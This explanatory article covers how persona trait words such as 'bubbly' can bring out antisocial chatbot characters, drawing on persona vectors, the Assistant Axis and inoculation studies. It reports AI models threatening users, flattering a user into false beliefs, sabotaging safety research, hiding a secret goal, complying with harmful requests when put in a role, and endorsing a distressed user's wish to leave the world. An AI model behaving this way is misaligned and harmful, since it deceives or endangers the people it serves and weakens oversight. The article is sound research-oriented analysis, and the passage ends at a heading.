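# How descriptive keywords set a chatbot's persona, and how they can make it antisocial

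## Personas, trait words and antisocial behaviour

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, programs that produce text by continuing the text they receive. The companies that build products on these models, and often the people who use them, shape how a chatbot comes across by describing it with phrases such as "you are a bubbly assistant" or "you are an intelligent and formal adviser". These short descriptions specify one or two qualities and leave out nearly everything else about the character, including its temper, its honesty and what it will refuse to do. The model fills in the missing traits, which are sometimes unpleasant.

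A chatbot's character can become harmful in two ways. A user may ask for a cruel character and get one, or a developer may ask for a harmless trait, such as cheerfulness, and get a character that is also manipulative. Cruelty is a *stated trait* in the first case because the description names it. Manipulativeness is an *implied trait* in the second because the model supplies it even though the description doesn't name it. It is not very surprising that a model can be nasty when told to be. Whether harmless words bring harmful implied traits with them is a harder question, and stating it properly takes some vocabulary from machine learning and psychology.

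### From next-word prediction to the Assistant persona

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text (strictly, to every token, which may be only part of a word). The software picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model on vast amounts of internet text, which produces a base model. A base model has no default character, but it is good at inferring who wrote a text, because the author's identity helps predict the next word. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes a test in which the writer pasted 143 words of a recent article by the journalist Timothy B. Lee into the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. The model identified Lee, even though it was released in 2024 and its training data could not have included the article.

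Base models make poor chatbots. A base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because quiz questions often come in lists. Researchers got around this by formatting the text as a conversation, with the question under a user's name and a space for an assistant's reply, so that the most likely continuation is an answer. But the word "assistant" determines very little about what the assistant is like.

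A *persona* is the character that a model's text presents, meaning its traits, values and manner. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into a chatbot, produces a default persona called the *Assistant persona*. Understanding AI recounts that, in its 2022 InstructGPT work, OpenAI trained a base model on chat sessions that people had written. It then hired 40 contractors to rank different replies and used reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others, to make the model favour the kind of reply that ranked high. The aim was what Anthropic had earlier called a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant.

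Developers use trait words to shape a chatbot during training, before any customer types one. Lambert, in *An Introduction to Character Training*, describes how Anthropic added character training to the making of Claude 3 in 2024. Staff listed the traits they wanted the model to have. For each trait, the model then generated relevant questions, answered them, and ranked its answers by how well they fitted the trait.

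Customers and developers can add more through text. The *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the operator (the business that runs the product) places before the user's first message. The model treats it as part of the text to continue, so a description there shifts the probabilities of every word that follows. This is called *conditioning*, and it changes the model's output without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. The same model can therefore serve as a bubbly shop assistant and a terse coding tool at the same time, given different system prompts. A *persona prompt* is any text that tells the model who or what to be, whether the operator writes it into the system prompt or a user types it into the chat.

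### Trait words and other ways to specify a character

A *trait descriptor* is a word or short phrase that names a quality of the persona, such as "bubbly", "intelligent" or "careless". *A Survey of Personality, Persona, and Profile in Conversational Agents and Chatbots* (Sutcliffe, 2024) lists other methods researchers have used to set personas, including character types from film and television ("Lovable Rogue"), short autobiographies ("I am an artist; I have four children"), lists of attributes such as age and gender, and historical figures such as Freud and Chopin. One list in the survey contains 638 trait words, including 234 positive and 292 negative ones.

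These forms give the model different kinds of information. Unlike the word "boastful", "Be Muhammad Ali" refers to a particular man, and the model can draw on all the interviews, fights, jokes and political stands in the training text about him. An occupation ("you are a doctor") brings a body of knowledge, a professional register and the temperament people tend to attribute to doctors. Demographic labels bring stereotypes, which is why Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) left gender and similar attributes out of the adjustable chatbot in *From Fixed to Flexible*.

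A rule of conduct such as "Never insult the user" forbids a specific act, so anyone can check a reply against it, whereas a trait word such as "polite" leaves open which acts go with it. In practice operators mix the two. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality*, a guide for operators, has a sample prompt that calls the agent "focused, formal, and exacting" and then tells it not to comment on the user's spelling or grammar. Another sample asks for an "enthusiastic and deeply knowledgeable" agent and warns against humour for its own sake. If a prompt like this produces unwanted behaviour, nobody can tell from the transcript alone whether an adjective or a rule caused it, so an experiment on trait words has to separate the two.

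The length of the persona prompt also matters. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) distinguishes between a single sentence that assigns a trait, a prompt built from keywords, and a longer description written by GPT-4. It suggests that the single sentence may be too abstract to change a model's answers on a personality test much. The longer description raised scores on almost all the traits for most models. A finding about a paragraph-long character sketch may therefore not hold for one adjective.

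All of these are prompts, but developers can also change a character by intervening inside the model. *Activation steering* adds a direction to the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. *Fine-tuning* changes the model's weights by training it on further examples. Lambert reports an experiment in which he and his colleagues set personas by system prompt, steering and fine-tuning, then told the models to break character. Personas set by system prompt broke easily, steering gave inconsistent results from model to model, and fine-tuned personas kept showing their traits.

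Retraining can also give a chatbot a persona that nobody described. CivAI's *Emergent Misalignment*, an interactive demonstration, fine-tunes GPT-4o on subtly wrong answers about health, mathematics and law. The resulting chatbot gives malicious replies to unrelated questions, such as whom to invite to a dinner party. This is evidence that traits are linked inside a model, so training on one kind of bad behaviour brings out others. The demonstration doesn't measure the effect of a word in a prompt, because it changes the model's weights rather than the prompt.

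### Trait words in current products

ChatGPT's settings menu lets users choose a personality by trait word. OpenAI's help page lists a neutral Default and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Infobae's *Activa la personalidad de ChatGPT que más te guste* listed the same six in August 2026. OpenAI describes each personality with more trait words, such as "warm and chatty" for Friendly and "sarcastic and dry" for Cynical. Friendly is probably the closest to "bubbly", though CivAI uses that word for ChatGPT's ordinary manner.

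Besides choosing from the menu, users can set warmth, enthusiasm and the number of emoji to more, less or default, as Engadget reported in *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (Komando, 2026) dates these controls to December 2025. OpenAI also changes the default persona. On 22 January 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, in what its *Model release notes* call a system prompt update, so at least part of the default persona is set by text that OpenAI can quickly rewrite.

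Other companies offer similar options. El Plural's *Cómo cambiar la personalidad de tu IA* (2026) reviewed eight chatbots, including Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Grok, and found that all of them let users adapt the replies, some through permanent settings and others through written instructions. Godwin's *How to change Amazon Alexa's voice and personality* (2026) explains how owners can change Alexa's personality by voice or in the app.

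A slider that adjusts a chatbot's persona may work by putting a trait description in the prompt. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues gave 60 people a chatbot with eight five-point sliders for qualities such as decency, vibrancy and subservience. With every message, the software added the current slider values to the prompt, which also defined each level. Participants wanted different characters for different tasks, but across all tasks they shared baseline preferences on three of the eight qualities: engagement, serviceability and decency.

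Companion characters, which people talk to for company or entertainment, rely more on named figures. Character.AI, for example, offers personas modelled on William Shakespeare and Percy Jackson. Companies also market chatbots with a phrase. Microsoft presented Xiaoice as a "sympathetic ear", and many users liked it. Microsoft also gave Tay the tagline "AI with zero chill", but soon withdrew the chatbot after problematic exchanges with the public. Taglines are advertising, so the two chatbots' different receptions don't show that either phrase caused the chatbot's behaviour.

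OpenAI states that choosing a personality changes only how ChatGPT communicates, not what it can do or the safety rules it follows. This implies that a developer can change a persona's manner without changing its conduct. OpenAI gives no measurements to support the claim, and its own experience with one setting shows that a harmless description can introduce a habit nobody requested.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors from GPT-5.1 onwards. Replies under ChatGPT's Nerdy setting made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly eighty times as many per reply as the rest. The setting's system prompt asked for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and did not mention goblins.

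The Nerdy prompt was only part of the cause. During training, OpenAI had used a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward scored replies with creature words above replies to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to replies where the Nerdy prompt was absent. OpenAI retired the setting in March 2026, yet GPT-5.5, which never had it, mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor. The habit was harmless, but the case matters for what follows because an outsider who saw only the prompt and the replies would have blamed the adjectives for something that the training reward had amplified.

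### The Big Five and the dark triad

Psychologists have studied trait words for much longer than programmers have. Many of them work from the lexical hypothesis, the idea that the important differences between people have left their mark on ordinary language. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert extracted nearly 18,000 English trait adjectives, as *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) notes. Later researchers asked people to rate themselves or others on such adjectives and used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which ratings rise and fall together. The adjectives fell into five groups, the *Big Five*:

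- Openness: curiosity, imagination and interest in ideas.
- Conscientiousness: order, care and self-control.
- Extraversion: sociability, energy and good cheer.
- Agreeableness: kindness, trust and cooperation.
- Neuroticism: a tendency to anxiety, anger and low mood.

Each dimension runs between two poles. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García and colleagues based a prompting method on this, using 104 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative" for low and high extraversion. *BIG5-CHAT* (2024) cites earlier work on people's writing that associates extraversion with social words and words of positive emotion, and openness with intellectual and cultural language.

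"Bubbly" and "intelligent" will serve as running examples. "Bubbly" is close in meaning to "cheerful", "energetic" and "talkative", and all four words are associated with extraversion. "Intelligent" is associated with openness, which some psychologists call intellect. Unlike "bubbly", it names an ability as well as a trait. An operator who writes "intelligent" into a system prompt presumably wants better answers, but the word may also change the chatbot's personality.

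Neither word describes agreeableness, the dimension on which hostile people score low. In people the five dimensions are largely separate, so knowing that someone is talkative tells you little about whether they are cruel. If a model's characters had the same structure, "bubbly" should be safe, but whether they do is disputed. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues cite researchers who doubt that human personality models apply to systems with no inner feelings or lived experience, and their own eight sliders come from a scheme that other researchers devised for GPT-3.

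Psychologists often measure three antisocial traits together, known as the *dark triad*. Machiavellianism is a cold readiness to manipulate people, narcissism is grandiosity and a sense of entitlement, and psychopathy is callousness combined with impulsiveness. A persona prompt can name such qualities directly, using words like "manipulative" or "callous", and any harm that results was then requested by whoever wrote the prompt. Researchers can also use a dark-triad questionnaire to test for these traits in personas whose prompts don't name them.

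### What counts as antisocial behaviour

For a chatbot, antisocial behaviour means hostility, threats, manipulation, deception, prejudice, or willing help with harm. The definition concerns what the chatbot does to people or helps someone do to them, whatever its tone, so sarcasm alone doesn't qualify. OpenAI, for example, describes its Cynical personality as irreverent but "not hostile". Lambert gives examples from versions of Llama 3.1 8B retrained to be sarcastic, caring, casual or poetic. When asked where to buy steroids, each version declined in its own style.

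In February 2024, users found that they could make Microsoft's Copilot hostile by complaining to it that they had to worship it under the name SupremacyAGI. Understanding AI reports that the chatbot often replied in that role, declared itself the user's master and threatened one user with pain, torture and death. Microsoft called the prompt an exploit and patched it. The users' own message had described a tyrant, so the hostility was part of the persona they requested.

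Flattery is a different failure from hostility. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that relied too heavily on short-term feedback from users, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the resulting replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". The company withdrew the update within days. Flattery can do serious damage. Over several weeks in 2025, GPT-4o persuaded a Canadian recruiter, Allan Brooks, that he had discovered mathematics capable of breaking all known encryption. A trait word like "warm" might well make a chatbot flatter more and threaten less, so a study that added the two together could find no change.

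Plain error is also different from deception. A chatbot makes a mistake if it gives the wrong dose of a medicine because it learned the wrong figure in training, but it deceives the user if it gives the same figure because its persona is meant to mislead. The two replies can be identical, and a benchmark that only checks answers against the facts will score them the same.

Experiments often mix these failures, so it helps to check what a given score counts. A common score is the *unsafe-response rate*, which some papers call the attack success rate. Experimenters send a model a set of harmful requests, a judge (often another language model) classes each reply as safe or unsafe, and the rate is the share of unsafe replies. It measures willing help with harm but is a poor guide to the other failures, since a persona could refuse every harmful request, insult the person who made it, and still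 have a rate of zero.

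## How trait words steer a model towards a character

Trait words may act on a chatbot through the same ability that let a base model identify Timothy B. Lee from his prose. When a system prompt begins "you are a bubbly assistant", the model has to continue a text in which someone bubbly is about to speak, and it learned from its training data how bubbly people talk. On this *inference account*, a trait word is evidence about the speaker, and the model fills in the rest of the character from the people in its training data who fit that evidence.

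### A sum over possible speakers

The account fits in one line of probability theory:

P(reply | description) = Σ P(reply | c) × P(c | description)

Here c stands for a character who might be speaking, and Σ is an instruction to add up the products for every such character.

- P(reply | description) is the probability of a particular reply when the prompt contains the description.
- P(c | description) is the probability that the speaker is character c, given the description.
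- P(reply | c) is the probability that character c would give that reply.

Each character contributes its likely replies in proportion to how well it fits the description. The formula summarises how the model behaves, perhaps only roughly, and doesn't mean that anyone programmed a list of characters into the model.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, gives the second term:

P(c | description) = P(description | c) × P(c) / P(description)

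P(c) is the *prior*, the weight on a character before any description is given. In a chatbot, post-training has put most of that weight on the Assistant persona. P(description | c) is the chance that text would describe such a character in those words, and through this term a description can imply traits it doesn't state. The dictionary definition of "bubbly" includes nothing unpleasant, but if novels, reviews and gossip columns often apply the word to people who crave attention, then it is evidence that the character does too. P(description) only scales the results so that they add up to one.

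The formula also relies on the assumption that once the character is settled, the adjective has no further effect on the reply. Without this assumption, the first term would also include the description, giving P(reply | c, description). People who doubt the inference account can reject this assumption.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose only three characters might be speaking: a neutral assistant, a cheerful host, and an attention-seeker who is charming until ignored. The numbers below are invented.

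| Character | Prior | Chance of being called "bubbly" | Product | Share after "bubbly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral assistant | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 26% |
| Cheerful host | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.036 | 51% |
| Attention-seeker | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.016 | 23% |

The products add up to 0.070, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The attention-seeker rises from 4% to about 23%, even though "bubbly" fits the cheerful host better. Almost nobody would call the neutral assistant bubbly, so probability moves from it to both of the other characters. The attention-seeker still becomes less likely relative to the host.

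Suppose the operator then adds "kind", and the chance of being called kind is 0.5 for the neutral assistant, 0.6 for the host and 0.1 for the attention-seeker. Assume also that the two words are independent for any one character. Multiplying each character's current probability by its chance of being called kind, then rescaling, lowers the attention-seeker's probability to about 5% and raises the host's to 67%.

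Suppose instead that the prompt contains only "bubbly", and the chatbot gives one sulky reply. A neutral assistant would give such a reply with probability 0.001, a host with probability 0.01 and an attention-seeker with probability 0.3. The reply is now part of the text the model must continue, so it counts as evidence just as the description did, and the probability of the attention-seeker rises to about 93%. The "Waluigi effect", the idea that a well-behaved character can collapse into its opposite, relies on this kind of update.

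With no description at all, the same sulky reply would have raised the probability of the attention-seeker from 4% to 89%, close to the 93% reached with "bubbly". The word matters because it makes the first sulky reply more likely. The calculated chance of sulking is 1.35% with no description, 7.4% with "bubbly", and 2.2% with "bubbly" and "kind".

All this depends on the invented value of 0.40. If writers called attention-seekers bubbly as rarely as they do neutral assistants, with probability 0.02, the word would lower the attention-seekers' share to about 1.5%. Probability theory alone can't show whether a harmless word makes a harmful character more likely, because that depends on what the model learned about which words describe which characters, and on how much of that learning remains after post-training.

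### The persona selection model

Researchers have held versions of this view for several years. Shanahan and colleagues, for example, argued in 2023 that role play and simulation are useful ways to understand how language models behave. In February 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah, three researchers at Anthropic, named the idea and gathered the evidence for it in *The Persona Selection Model*, without claiming that it was original. They propose that a model learns during its initial training to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and fictional robots, and that post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves.

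Most of the evidence from Marks and colleagues concerns training rather than prompts. To predict the effect of training a model to give reply y to message x, they suggest asking what sort of character would give that reply. They expect the Assistant to become more like that character. This explains why a model that learns to write insecure code may start to express a wish to harm people. A programmer who quietly sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious, and a model trained on text about such people may associate sabotage with malice.

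Inoculation prompting, a style of training, provides a better test. Developers train the model on the same insecure code but have the user's message ask for it, and the model does not become broadly malicious. The two training sets are nearly identical and differ mainly in what the code implies about its writer, so the result is hard to explain without something like inference about a character. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, also reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks made it sabotage safety research, and that explicitly asking it to cheat during training removed this effect.

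Another experiment is closer to using a trait word in a prompt. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it responded in German, although its training included no examples of an assistant doing so.

Stock characters can also supply traits that nobody specified. Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a thought about not revealing its "secret goal of", and the model completed the sentence with making paperclips. Anthropic had no reason to train Claude to want paperclips, but an AI that secretly wants them is a familiar villain in writing about AI.

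Researchers have also found evidence inside the models, whose activations they can break into *features*, patterns that each tend to correspond to one concept. Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o that they named "toxic persona". It was more active in copies of the model that fine-tuning had made malicious. Strengthening it made the model more malicious, and weakening it had the opposite effect. The feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, which suggests that fine-tuning brought out a kind of character the model had already learned.

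The theory does not easily explain some behaviour. Chatbots sometimes state that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, a mistake that a character who is good at mathematics would not make. Certain strings of near-gibberish make them comply with harmful requests, though reading gibberish would not make a sensible person more compliant. Marks and colleagues reply that in such cases the model portrays the Assistant badly, much as a weak novelist might give a brilliant character a stupid line. They may be right, but this reply makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender can attribute almost any unhuman behaviour to poor portrayal.

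They are also unsure how complete the theory is. On one view, the model is like a neutral simulator with no aims of its own, and the Assistant accounts for everything purposeful that the chatbot does. On the opposite view, the model has its own aims and plays the Assistant as a mask. One of their experiments counts against the purest form of the neutral simulator, because a pure predictor of text would not be expected to favour outcomes that suit the Assistant. They wrote a user's message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it prefers if a coin landed heads and a task it dislikes if it landed tails, then let the model continue the message. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In many variants of the test, the base model typically chose heads and tails about equally often.

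For this reason the formula is an approximation when applied to a chatbot. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning is just conditioning, with each training example acting as evidence about the speaker. They also warn that features carried over from pre-training may be easier to find than features that post-training creates, which would bias the internal evidence towards pre-training features. Anthropic adds that chatbots may become less like characters from text as post-training grows longer and more intensive.

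### The rival reading: "bubbly" as an instruction about style

A simpler explanation is that post-training rewards a chatbot for following instructions, and "bubbly" is an instruction. On this account, the model has learned that operators who write the word want exclamation marks and cheerful phrasing, so it produces them without inferring who is speaking. In the formula, the character c stays fixed as the Assistant, and the adjective affects the reply directly through P(reply | c, description), a dependence that the short form omits. OpenAI's claim that choosing a personality changes only how ChatGPT communicates fits this explanation.

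Both explanations predict exclamation marks, so these can't be used to distinguish between them. A better test would be behaviour unrelated to style, such as whether the chatbot admits a mistake or agrees to write a phishing email. An unrequested change in that behaviour would not be enough to confirm the inference account, because a quirk of training can also cause one, as happened with OpenAI's goblins. The inference account predicts more specifically that the added traits should be ones that occur together in people described in text as bubbly.

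Comparing the prompt "you are bubbly" with "you are the usual assistant; write this in a bubbly style" might separate the two readings more cleanly. The second prompt gives an innocent reason for the cheerfulness, as an inoculation prompt does for insecure code. If the inference account is right, the model should therefore show fewer of the other traits that "bubbly" implies with this prompt. If "bubbly" is only a style instruction, the model should behave the same way under both prompts. Adding "kind" to a prompt would be another test. If the inference account is right, it should reduce manipulation even in tasks where the tone of the reply hardly matters, such as choosing which product to recommend.

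Researchers can also look for the character in the model's internal activity. If "bubbly" works as evidence about a speaker, it should activate the patterns the model uses to represent bubbly people in stories, along with patterns for traits the prompt doesn't name.

### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues developed a way to look for such patterns in 2025. A *persona vector* is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. Researchers who use the method work through roughly these steps:

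1. They write a short definition of the trait. *Steering at the Source* (2026), a later study, defines evil as "actively seeking to harm, manipulate, and cause suffering to humans".
2. They write one set of instructions that tells the model to show the trait and an opposite set that tells it not to. They also write questions that give the trait a chance to appear. To test for evil, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, asked what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.
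3. They collect replies to the questions under both sets of instructions, and a second model scores each reply for the trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) used a scale from 0 to 100 and kept a pair only if the reply meant to show the trait scored at least 50 and its opposite scored below 50.
4. They record the model's activations at each layer (each successive stage of processing) and average them over all the tokens in a reply.
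5. They average over all the replies that show the trait, do the same for the replies that don't, and subtract the second average from the first.

In symbols, with h for a reply's averaged activations at a given layer:

v = mean of h (replies with the trait) − mean of h (replies without it)

To check that v represents the trait, researchers add it to the model's activations, a technique called activation steering. InfoQ's *Anthropic Investigates How Large Language Models Develop a Character* reports that adding the "evil" vector made a model talk about unethical acts, and adding the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user. Researchers can also estimate how strongly the trait is present without steering the model, by measuring how far its activations point along v.

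InfoQ reports that when a system prompt deliberately pushed a model towards a trait, the matching vector became active. According to Marks and colleagues, examples of the trait in the conversation shift the same vectors as examples in the training data. This supports the idea that describing a character and training one have something in common. But the system prompts InfoQ describes asked for the trait directly. To predict traits that a word only implies, a researcher would need to put a harmless word such as "bubbly" in the prompt and check whether the vectors for sycophancy or evil become active.

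A single trait word also seems to cover several behaviours. Marks and colleagues note that the evil vector breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tracked the vectors through a model's pretraining and found that they kept changing throughout, mostly early on. It also sorted "evil" replies by a psychologist's list of the roots of evil. Sadism increased at the start, while wounded pride and misguided idealism stayed rare, partly because the extraction prompts tended to bring out some kinds of evil more than others.

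That last finding points to a weakness in the method. A persona vector comes from instructions that name the trait, so it captures everything the model does differently when asked for that trait, including changes of style. A "bubbly" vector would contain the exclamation marks as well as anything else the model associates with the word, so it alone could not show which of the two readings is right. Comparing many characters at once gives a better idea of which traits go together.

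### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues made such a comparison in *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), using the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive, and used five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. One question was how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which an acerbic character and a diplomatic one would answer differently. Another model judged whether each reply was in character. The researchers discarded the replies that were not and averaged the activations of the rest, much as researchers do to make persona vectors.

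They then used principal component analysis, a standard method, to find the directions along which the roles differed most. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. Hundreds of characters therefore differ mostly in comparatively few ways, and a prompt that pushes the model along one of these directions is likely to change several traits at once.

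The most important direction was nearly the same in all three models. Consultants, evaluators and reviewers were towards one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans were towards the other. The default Assistant was near the far end, on the consultants' side. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the default Assistant's average activations and the average for all the fully played roles. The axis pointed in much the same direction as the most important one.

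They repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles. Traits such as "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" fell at the Assistant's end of the main direction, while "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" fell at the other. A person can easily have a light-hearted trait like flippancy without a hostile one like bitterness. In these models, both fall on the same side of the main direction, though the smaller directions may still distinguish them.

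Much of this structure seems to come from the initial training, since the main directions in Gemma's base model were nearly identical to those in the chatbot version. Lu and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma and Llama towards the Assistant's end and asked them to complete "I would describe myself as". Both then produced more words like "friendly", "kind" and "helpful". Gemma also produced fewer words like "energetic", "outgoing" and "enthusiastic", which are close in meaning to "bubbly". Llama produced fewer like "creative", "curious" and "open-minded", which belong to openness, the dimension associated with "intelligent". So "bubbly" or "intelligent" might pull a model away from its default. This evidence is weak because each effect appeared in only one of the two models and came from steering rather than from a prompt.

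Ordinary conversation can also move a chatbot away from the default. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with no persona prompt. The chatbots stayed near the Assistant's end when the conversation was about coding or writing, but drifted away when a user confided emotional troubles, pressed them about their own nature, or asked them to write in a particular voice.

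The user's latest message largely predicted where the next reply would fall on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but it predicted little of the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). In another test, the researchers told Qwen to play an information broker who deals in insider trading. After a run of ordinary how-to questions, it moved back towards the default and then refused to help with a fake passport about half the time. Chatbots evidently do not always lock into a character as firmly as the 93% in the worked example would suggest. A user's ordinary questions are also evidence about the conversation, and they can move the model back towards the Assistant.

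Lu and colleagues put the models into each of the 275 roles, asked an unrelated question, and then made a harmful request. The further the first answer lay from the Assistant's end, the more often the second was harmful. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful replies. The particular role also matters, since an angel and a demon lie about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gives more harmful replies. Moving away from the default seems to make bad behaviour possible, and whether it happens seems to depend on the kind of character the model moves towards.

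The researchers also tried to prevent the movement. Their method, *activation capping*, sets a minimum level along the axis and corrects the activations only when they fall below it:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h points along v, and τ is the minimum. The formula raises ⟨h, v⟩ to τ if it is below τ and otherwise changes nothing. The researchers set τ at about the level typical of the Assistant and applied the cap at several layers at once.

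They tested the cap on 1,100 prompts that asked the model to play a character who would comply with a harmful request. Without the cap, 65.3% to 88.5% of these prompts succeeded, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% of the harmful requests alone. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their results on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. It also helped in a long conversation where nobody had asked for harm, but Llama had come to endorse a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the conversation with the cap, Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

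Capping changes the activations directly, so this is good evidence that movement along the axis contributes to harm rather than merely accompanying it. However, the test prompts described characters such as a violent extremist, so most of the harm that capping removed was harm the model had been prompted to produce. The users were simulated, and the three models were neither the largest available nor trained to reason before replying.

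### How much the model matters

Trait words affect models differently, because post-training changes which characters a model can easily adopt. In July 2026 Zeng and colleagues audited 53 traits in two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They extracted a persona vector for each trait, added it at increasing strengths, and had a judge score the replies from 0 to 100. They called a trait *natural* if the model already showed it strongly without the vector, *steerable* if the model showed little of it until they added the vector, and *intractable* if the vector had little effect or they could not extract one.

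Both models were helpful and businesslike by default. They also showed all nine traits that suit an AI agent at work, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented. A psychologist judged which of 17 traits that a therapist might show were desirable, and these judgments matched the models' defaults on 16. Steering had its largest effects on traits that the models did not show by default, including exaggeration, flattery and making things up.

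The models differed most on general personality traits. In Qwen3-8B, 16 of the 19 general traits were steerable and none was intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, only seven were steerable, seven were natural and four were intractable. The standard method failed altogether on the remaining trait, evil, because gpt-oss-20b refused to produce examples whenever the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt. This refusal means that post-training had taught the model a response to the request itself. A simple version of the inference account would not predict the refusal, because it implies that a word as strong as "evil" should overwhelm any prior.

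The model could still portray the character. Zeng and colleagues took an evil vector from a version of gpt-oss-20b that someone else had retrained to be amoral, and added it to the original model. This raised the average evil score to as high as 61.6 out of 100. Scores varied greatly between replies, and some replies still ended in a refusal after the model wrote, in the reasoning it produces before answering, that it was heading towards harmful content. A model's refusal to play a character therefore does not prove that it is unable to.

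In the audit, the researchers also added the vectors for each of the 171 possible pairs of the 19 general traits to Qwen3-8B. Both traits came through in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both largely collapsed in 40. In all 40 collapses, both traits were steerable. If trait words behave the same way, a second adjective will not always add its effect to the first as neatly as "kind" did in the worked example. But the vectors were added at full strength, and words in a prompt may interfere with each other less. The study also used gpt-oss-20b to judge replies, including its own. The researchers did not compare the trait vectors with random ones of the same size, so some of the measured effects may not be specific to the trait.

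### An invented word that brought out an antisocial persona

It is hard to tell where the effects of ordinary trait words come from because those words already have many associations, whereas a newly invented word has none. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (September 2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter base model from NVIDIA to test whether the model could learn to confine bad behaviour to prompts that contained the new word.

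They first trained the model on documents about AI systems that behaved badly only in a special mode named by the new word. They then taught it to hold a conversation, and finally fine-tuned it on reckless medical, financial and sporting advice with the word in every system prompt. When tested without the word, the model gave misaligned replies to 21% of questions that invited risky advice, and averaged 17% on six broader tests. A comparison model that had the same fine-tuning without the special documents scored 49% and 41%. With the word in the system prompt, the first model's misalignment rose sharply, to about the same level as the comparison model's under that prompt.

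O'Brien and colleagues also gave the model a personality test. Adding the word to the prompt raised its scores on all three dark-triad traits from low to near the top of the scale. Conscientiousness and agreeableness fell, extraversion and neuroticism rose, and openness hardly changed. The meaningless word had brought out something like a complete character, including traits that the prompt didn't name.

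The model learned to associate the word with this character during training, probably during fine-tuning. The researchers made other versions of the model, trained on documents that linked the word to baking, to the Golden Gate Bridge, or to no change in behaviour. After the same fine-tuning on reckless advice, these versions became about as misaligned as the others when the word appeared. The source of the personality scores is less clear, because they come from the version whose documents also linked the new word to deception, sadism and power-seeking. That version may have learned its dark-triad traits from those documents rather than inferring them from the bad advice.

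Words that were never in the fine-tuning prompts had a similar effect. The documents had described the special mode as a kind of quarantine without using the word "quarantine". Telling the model that it was an AI assistant "in quarantine mode" raised its rate of risky advice from 21% to 51%. "Sandbox" raised it to 38% and "simulation" to 43%. None of these words raised the rate before the fine-tuning on reckless advice. The model seems to have connected the new word with ordinary words of similar meaning, as one would expect from the inference account. But all three prompts also had the same sentence pattern as the fine-tuning prompts, which may have caused part of the rise.

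Another result fits the account less well. Versions of the model trained by reinforcement learning often still gave misaligned replies when the prompt used the new word only to state that its mode did not apply, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. A reader who treated the prompt as evidence about the speaker would take "not" into account. These models responded more to the presence of the word than to the meaning of the sentence, so an operator who writes "bubbly but never manipulative" cannot assume that the model will take "never" into account.

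## Whether trait words change conduct or only self-description

Much of the evidence that trait words work on chatbots comes from personality tests. Researchers describe a character to a model, give it a questionnaire, and usually find that its answers fit the description. But an operator who writes "kind" in a system prompt wants the chatbot to treat people kindly, and a model could answer a questionnaire as a kind person would without doing that. Likewise, if trait words changed only how a model describes itself, "bubbly" could not make it manipulate anyone, even if it raised the model's score on a dark-triad test.

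### The adjective method

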